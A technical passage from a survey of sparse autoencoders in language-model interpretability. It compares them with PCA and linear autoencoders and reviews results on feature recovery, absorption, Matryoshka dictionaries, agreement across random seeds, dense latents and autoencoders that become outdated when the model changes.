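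### Sparsity in place of a rank limit

PCA emerges from a linear autoencoder because the narrow layer can represent only some directions, so training has to choose between them. A wide layer can reconstruct the input without making that choice. For any m perpendicular unit vectors q_1, …, q_m, we can assign each q_i a pair of ReLU units that compute ReLU(q_i·x) and ReLU(−q_i·x), with decoder columns q_i and −q_i. Together the pairs reproduce every input exactly, whichever directions we chose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the sparsity penalty as a safeguard against learning a simple identity map.

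A two-dimensional example shows how the penalty selects directions. Suppose that the inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each equally likely. The variance is 0.5 along every direction, so PCA has no preferred axes. Let four ReLU units have decoder columns ±q_1 and ±q_2, where q_1 is at angle θ to the first axis and q_2 is perpendicular to it. Every θ allows perfect reconstruction. Each input then needs latent values of size |cos θ| and |sin θ|, with an L1 cost of

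|cos θ| + |sin θ|.

The sum of the absolute latent values is 1 on the axes, 1.37 at 30 degrees and 1.41 at 45 degrees. The sum of the squared latent values is 1 at every angle, so a squared penalty would not favour any angle. If we let the penalty shrink the latent values as well, the minimum loss at β = 0.1 is 0.098 on the axes and 0.136 at 45 degrees.

The L1 cost depends on θ because of the shape of the data's distribution, not its covariance. Gaussian data with the same covariance would be distributed identically in every direction, so the cost would not vary with θ. Like the nonlinear autoencoders of Conde Mendes and colleagues, sparse autoencoders can therefore respond to structure that PCA cannot detect.

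TopK selects the axes only if it allows few enough active units. If one unit may be active, the error is sin²θ for angles up to 45 degrees, so it is lowest at the axes. If two may be active, the error is zero at every angle, so TopK leaves the rotation undetermined, as in a linear autoencoder.

The L1 penalty also has a different threshold from weight decay. If a feature has size a on some input and no other feature interferes, the best latent value is a − β/2, or zero if a is smaller than β/2. The L1 threshold therefore applies to the feature's size on each input, whereas weight decay in a linear autoencoder compares λ with a variance over the whole dataset. A feature of size 1 that occurs in one input in a thousand has a variance of about 0.001. A linear autoencoder with λ = 0.01 would drop it, but a sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty of β = 0.1 would keep it at 0.95 of its size. *Feature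 Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the L1 penalty rewards smaller latent values even when the same units stay active. TopK avoids this shrinkage.

### The lengths of the decoder columns

The L1 penalty works only if something fixes the lengths of the decoder columns. Multiplying a column by 10 and dividing the unit's encoder weights and bias by 10 leaves the output unchanged but cuts the unit's L1 penalty to a tenth. Training could repeat this rescaling indefinitely, shrinking the penalty toward zero without making the code any sparser. A linear autoencoder with weight decay on only one of its two matrices has the same problem.

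The standard recipe therefore keeps every column at length one, which also removes the freedom to rescale ReLU units, as Paulo and Belrose note. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) remove the part of each column's gradient that points along the column, so that a training step turns the column rather than lengthening it, and they rescale the columns to length one. With TopK, rescaling a unit is not a symmetry even without this constraint, because it changes which latent values are largest.

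Without fixed lengths, weight decay would treat a ReLU unit much as it treats a linear one. Let the unit have encoder weights v, bias b and decoder column w, with the penalty λ(‖v‖² + b² + ‖w‖²). Among all rescalings that leave the output unchanged, the lowest penalty is

2λ‖w‖√(‖v‖² + b²),

and it occurs when ‖v‖² + b² = ‖w‖². Under gradient flow, the difference between the two sides of this equation shrinks as e^(−4λt), exactly as the imbalance does in a linear autoencoder.

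The soft threshold survives too, at least for a unit that does not interact with others. Suppose that it has no bias and that its encoder weights and decoder column point along the same direction. Let a be the mean over all inputs of the squared component along that direction, counting inputs on which the unit is inactive as zero. If the unit reconstructs the fraction p of this component, its share of the loss is a(1 − p)² + 2λp. The best fraction is

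p = max(0, 1 − λ/a).

Weight decay can switch off whole units, but it does not limit how many are active on one input. In the two-dimensional example, a is 0.25 for each of the four units at every θ, so weight decay shrinks them all equally and does not favour the axes. If the decoder columns have fixed length and only the encoder has weight decay, even the threshold disappears, and the best fraction becomes a/(a + λ), which has the same form as the shrinkage from denoising.

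### When sparse training recovers the true directions

Suppose there are F true features with directions f_1, …, f_F, and each input is a sum Σ h_i f_i with only a few positive coefficients h_i. Sparsity alone does not guarantee that the features can be recovered from these inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If f_1 and f_2 always appear as the sum f_1 + f_2, the inputs look the same as if they contained a single feature in that direction.

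Even someone who knew all the features might not be able to tell which of them are present. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists conditions that make it possible to tell, such as low mutual coherence, which means that no two features point in nearly the same or opposite directions. It adds that researchers have little understanding of whether sparse autoencoders learn dictionaries (sets of decoder columns) that meet such conditions. The encoder, a single linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, may also be too weak to find the solutions that the theory describes.

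Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example in which both problems occur. Three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

f_1 = (0, 1), f_2 = (0.87, −0.5) and f_3 = (−0.87, −0.5).

The features f_1, f_2 and f_3 add up to zero, so the coefficients (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce the same input, (0.17, 0.3). No method could detect from this input that f_3 was present. A ReLU encoder whose rows are the features themselves returns (0.3, 0, 0), so it misses f_2 as well. The encoder causes this second error, because the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) would have reconstructed the input exactly.

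Cui and colleagues claim that these tied weights minimise the reconstruction error whenever the overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The claim is false for the three features above if the weights can have any length. On the input f_1 + f_2, two units each return 0.5, so the reconstruction is half as long as the input. If half of the inputs are such pairs and half are single features, the mean error is 0.125. Increasing all the weights by 5% lowers the error to 0.106.

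Their positive result is that the best weights recover all the features when sparsity is extreme, meaning that almost every non-empty input contains just one feature. But the theorem assumes that no two features have a positive inner product, and a space of m dimensions can contain at most 2m such directions. For GPT-2 that is 1,536, far fewer than users hope to find with 16,384 units.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove recovery in a setting with many more features than dimensions. They draw the entries of each feature independently from a Gaussian distribution, which makes the features nearly perpendicular when the dimension is high. Their algorithm, bias adaptation, adjusts each unit's bias so that the unit is active on a chosen fraction of the inputs. The version in the theorem simplifies this:

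1. Start many units in random directions and give them all the same fixed negative bias.
2. Move each unit's weights towards the inputs on which it is active, weighted by how strongly it responds.
3. Rescale the weights to length one and repeat.

If there are enough units, at least one unit starts much closer to each feature than to any other. The bias makes this unit respond mainly to inputs that contain a lot of that feature. The other features vary among those inputs and partly average out, so the next step turns the unit further towards its feature. The theorem states that after a constant number of steps, with high probability, every feature has a unit almost perfectly aligned with it.

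The theorem's conditions are demanding. If each unit is active on a fraction p of the inputs and each input contains s features of equal strength, the required number of units is roughly

F(1/p)^s.

With p = 0.01 and s = 3, this means a million units per feature. The number is so large because the proof makes the output weights vanishingly small, so the units train independently and several may learn the same feature. In simulations with output weights of ordinary size, a few units per feature were enough, because a feature that one unit has learned disappears from the remaining error and the other units learn different features.

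The fraction p must also suit the data. When there are very many features, p must lie between about 1/F and m/F. For 65,536 features in 100 dimensions, this is between 0.0015% and 0.15% of inputs. All features must also occur about equally often. In a simulation with 384 features in 100 dimensions, recovery fell markedly once half of the features occurred less than 30% as often as the rest. An improved version with a different target fraction for each group of units still recovered a good part of the rare features when they occurred less than 10% as often.

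The theorem guarantees that each feature has a matching unit, but some units may match no feature. When units far outnumber features, a user who inspects one unit cannot tell whether it matches a feature. The theorem also does not cover training with an L1 penalty or TopK. A synthetic test suggests that training can fall far short of what is possible in principle. In the runs of *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), at most 3.6% of the true features had their own decoder column with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (an angle below about 18 degrees). The paper treats this as a measurement under one protocol, not as evidence that recovery is impossible.

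### Combined, absorbed and merged features

A sparse autoencoder can have a low sparsity penalty without finding the true features. For decoder columns of length one, the triangle inequality implies that an exact reconstruction of x has an L1 penalty of at least ‖x‖, with equality only if every active column points along x. A wide autoencoder can therefore lower its penalty by devoting a column to each common combination of features. If the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), two columns along the axes represent the third input with a penalty of 2, and adding a column halfway between the axes reduces that penalty to about 1.41.

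Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call this feature composition, where, for example, one unit represents "red triangle" and no unit represents "red" or "triangle" alone. They also describe feature absorption, which affects features that form a hierarchy. In a small language model trained on children's stories, a sparse autoencoder with 300 units had one that responded to words for girls and women, including names. In an autoencoder with 1,000 units, the corresponding unit no longer responded to "Lily", because another unit had specialised in that name. If the "Lily" unit's column includes the general direction, the autoencoder can represent the name with one active unit instead of the two needed for an accurate description. Neither problem has a counterpart in PCA, because its objective does not reward using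 fewer units.

Having too few units causes a different problem, which does come from the reconstruction error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows, in toy models and in sparse autoencoders trained on language models, that an autoencoder with fewer units than true features merges correlated features. The effect is stronger in narrower autoencoders.

A short calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that two perpendicular features of size 1 are each either present or absent, and that the only latent unit switches on exactly when f_1 is present. The best decoder column is then the mean input with f_1 minus the mean input without it,

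f_1 + [P(f_2 | f_1) − P(f_2 | no f_1)]f_2.

If f_2 accompanies f_1 half the time and otherwise occurs in 10% of inputs, the column is f_1 + 0.4f_2, which is 22 degrees from the direction of f_1. The column is correct only if the features are independent or another unit already represents f_2.

Like a sparse autoencoder, PCA merges correlated features because it minimises squared error with too few units. If two features have equal variance and any positive correlation, the leading principal direction lies exactly halfway between them. This is correct for PCA, which is meant to find uncorrelated directions of large variance, but it is an error in a sparse autoencoder, because the user wants the features themselves. The shared mechanism makes this one of the closer parallels between the two methods. Chanin and colleagues think that both conditions, correlated features and too few units, almost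 certainly hold for sparse autoencoders trained on language models.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues address absorption with an idea very close to nested dropout. The loss of their Matryoshka sparse autoencoder sums the reconstruction errors from a series of prefixes, where each prefix is the first m latent units for a different m. They took the idea from Matryoshka Representation Learning, which trains embeddings that remain useful when shortened, and do not cite nested dropout.

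Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 units, so training distinguished only five groups, and swapping two units in the same group leaves the loss unchanged. Nested dropout with every truncation point orders each unit separately. In the linear case, with prefixes of two and four units, the first two units together project onto the span of u_1 and u_2, and the last two onto the span of u_3 and u_4, but the basis within each pair remains arbitrary. Bussmann and colleagues also tried prefixes of random length, which are closer to nested dropout, but the fixed prefixes gave slightly better results on the larger model.

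To see why prefixes discourage absorption, suppose that a general feature f_P occurs in half of the inputs and a more specific feature f_C accompanies it in half of those. The two features are perpendicular and each has size 1. Consider a prefix with a single unit that is either on or off. If the unit is on whenever f_P is present, the lowest error the prefix can reach is 0.125. If the unit is off when f_C is also present, leaving those inputs to a later unit, the error of the prefix rises to 0.33. The nested loss therefore favours a unit that responds to every occurrence of f_P.

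The same calculation also has a drawback for the dictionary, because the best column for this prefix is f_P + 0.5f_C, which merges the general feature with the specific one in a single unit. The inner dictionaries are narrow autoencoders and have the weakness described by Chanin and colleagues, who used their analysis to propose an improved Matryoshka variant.

The experiment used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on 500 million tokens of text. It compared the autoencoder with BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit to a whole batch so that some inputs can have more active units than others. Both autoencoders averaged 40 active units per token.

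| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of feature absorption | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Units needed to identify a word's first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The absorption test also used first letters. The test was for tokens on which the unit for a letter did not respond because a unit for the specific token responded instead. Matryoshka autoencoders were better than all the alternatives at removing one concept without disturbing others. Their automatic interpretability scores were about the same as those for BatchTopK, and training them took about 50% longer.

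Matryoshka autoencoders explain less variance because the best small sparse dictionary need not be part of the best large one, so training has to trade off performance at different sizes. A linear autoencoder with a nested loss has no such trade-off and loses nothing at full width. For the same reason, the proof of ordered recovery does not extend to Matryoshka autoencoders. They reliably put general features before specific ones in these tests, but no theorem establishes which features they find. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that the hierarchy does not guarantee the same features in different training runs.

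### Agreement between random seeds

If sparse autoencoders found the true features, runs from different random weights should find the same ones. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reported some early evidence for such agreement in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Their training was robust across two seeds, which changed the training samples as well as the initial weights.

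Paulo and Belrose tested this more directly. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 units on the output of the feedforward network in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. All runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They then paired the units of two autoencoders one to one to maximise the average similarity. A unit counted as shared if it had the same partner whether the pairing used encoder weights or decoder columns, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

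Only 42% of the units were shared between two runs. Among nine runs, about 35% of the units in a given autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For an autoencoder with 131,000 units on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Agreement rose with longer training, but fell when the autoencoder had more units or more of them could be active. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than those with TopK. Many of the unshared units had clear interpretations, so a user could not have recognised them as unshared from a single run.

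Gerasimov and colleagues followed this up with 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units and 64 active at a time. The starting weights were again the only difference between runs. For each unit, they counted how many other runs contained a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the unit's own, and the average was about 75% of runs. They call a unit stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

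The average of 75% is the figure to compare with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose reported. The higher figure does not refute the earlier result, because the two studies used different models and different parts of them, and Gerasimov and colleagues trained half as many units and did not require the encoder weights to match. The next table shows how agreement depends on the type of autoencoder. JumpReLU gives each unit a learned threshold below which its value is zero, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active units.

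| Type | Active units | Variance explained | Stable units | Unstable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Both studies found that TopK runs agree less when more units may be active. The same happens in the two-dimensional example, where a limit of one active unit selects the axes and a limit of two leaves the rotation free. The L1 penalty favours the axes in either case, which may be why it produces the most stable units. However, JumpReLU matched the explained variance of TopK with 80 active units and had far fewer unstable units, so good reconstruction does not require as much instability as TopK shows.

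Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable units resemble the arbitrary basis of a linear autoencoder. They found that the decoder columns of the unstable units in one run lay largely in the same subspace as those in another. By one measure, these columns effectively fill between 59% and 65% of the available 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for the stable units. Subspaces that large overlap considerably even by chance. The stronger evidence is that the leading directions from one run described the unstable columns of another run almost as well as that run's own leading directions did.

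They also tested the explanation on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Of 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. Different runs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly and consistently. Columns for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, although the runs agreed much better on the subspace. The theory predicts this failure, because 20 directions in a plane are necessarily close together and so violate the low-coherence condition.

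Here, as in a linear autoencoder without a penalty, training recovers the subspace but not the individual directions. The cause differs slightly, because rotating the latent units of a sparse autoencoder generally changes both the output and the sparsity. Different runs therefore end at separate local minima, whose losses may be nearly equal. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to these minima. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their experiments support one mechanism but do not prove that it produces every unstable unit in a real model.

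Between 10 million and 10 billion training tokens, the unstable fraction fell, then levelled off at about 8%. The unstable units seem to matter less than the stable ones. Removing a random selection of unstable units lowered the explained variance only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable units lowered it much more. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often across runs and trained them briefly. These were more stable than ordinary autoencoders and reconstructed nearly as well.

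Agreement between runs is a useful check because interpretability scores can be misleading. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most units became unstable, yet many still received plausible automatic explanations. However, agreement does not prove correctness, since two runs of PCA always agree, and every run of a narrow sparse autoencoder may merge the same correlated features.

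### Densely active units and the leading principal direction

Some units of a sparse autoencoder are active on a large share of all tokens. These units may be reconstructing the leading principal subspace, since a few principal directions account for much of the variance of language-model activations and nearly every token has some component along them. The autoencoder would need a pair of ReLU units with opposite decoder columns for each direction.

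Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this explanation and found it only partly right. One pair of units with opposite columns consistently reconstructed most of the first principal direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.75, which still allows an angle of up to 41 degrees. The other units did not align with the leading directions, or even with the space spanned by the first five.

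Allowing the autoencoder more active units did not produce more pairs, and changing the number of units in the dictionary made little difference. This is evidence against the explanation that the sparsity limit prevents further pairs because each would keep one unit active on almost every token. The prediction from PCA therefore holds only for the first direction, and variance alone does not explain why most dense units exist.

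### An outdated sparse autoencoder as an outdated subspace

A sparse autoencoder can become outdated when the language model changes. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, studied this for models trained repeatedly on their own output, and explained the results with a linear autoencoder. Let P_0 be the projection onto the leading subspace of the old activations, P the projection for the new ones and S the new covariance matrix. Keeping the old projection raises the reconstruction error by

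tr[(P − P_0)S].

If θ_1, …, θ_k are the principal angles between the two subspaces, which measure how far one must turn to reach the other, the extra error lies between

(σ_k² − σ_{k+1}²) Σ sin²θ_i and (σ_1² − σ_m²) Σ sin²θ_i.

For the box with k = 2, if the old plane is tilted 30 degrees from the new one, the extra error is between 0.19 and 0.94, compared with a minimum error of 0.25. Adding the same variance in every direction causes no extra error, because the subspace stays the same.

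Gupte and colleagues also argue that after the linear autoencoder adapts to the new activations, its latent units may be rotated even if it reconstructs as well as before. A linear classifier that uses all the units can undo the rotation and loses nothing, but one that uses only one or two units may do worse, because information that was in one unit is now spread over several.

In the experiments, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B went through five generations of training, each on about five million tokens produced by the previous generation. Control models received the same amount of training on real text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

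The original sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of each new generation less well, relative to the controls. In Gemma, this decline was small in an early layer and large in a late one. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on the new activations closed most of the reconstruction gap for both models. In Pythia, classifiers that used only the one, two or five most relevant units still performed worse than in the control after fine-tuning, while classifiers that used all the units performed little or no worse. Gemma did not show this pattern consistently. Each sequence of models had only one training run, so the difference between Pythia and Gemma could be partly due to chance.

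These results are consistent with the linear account, but they do not test its formulas. Gupte and colleagues describe the analysis as a tractable model of outdated autoencoders, not "an exact model of nonlinear SAE training", and they do not use the bound to predict the size of the damage. The model also differs greatly from the experiments. A linear autoencoder can become outdated only if k is smaller than m, because with k = m the projection is the identity and no change in the data can harm it. The sparse autoencoders for Pythia had between 4,096 and 65,536 units for 768 dimensions, and the widest one suffered the most damage. Rotating their latent units would also change their reconstructions and sparsity, so a rotation that leaves the loss unchanged cannot explain why single units were weaker after fine-tuning. The linear model illustrates why reconstruction quality may not match the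 usefulness of single units, but the cause in these autoencoders remains unknown.
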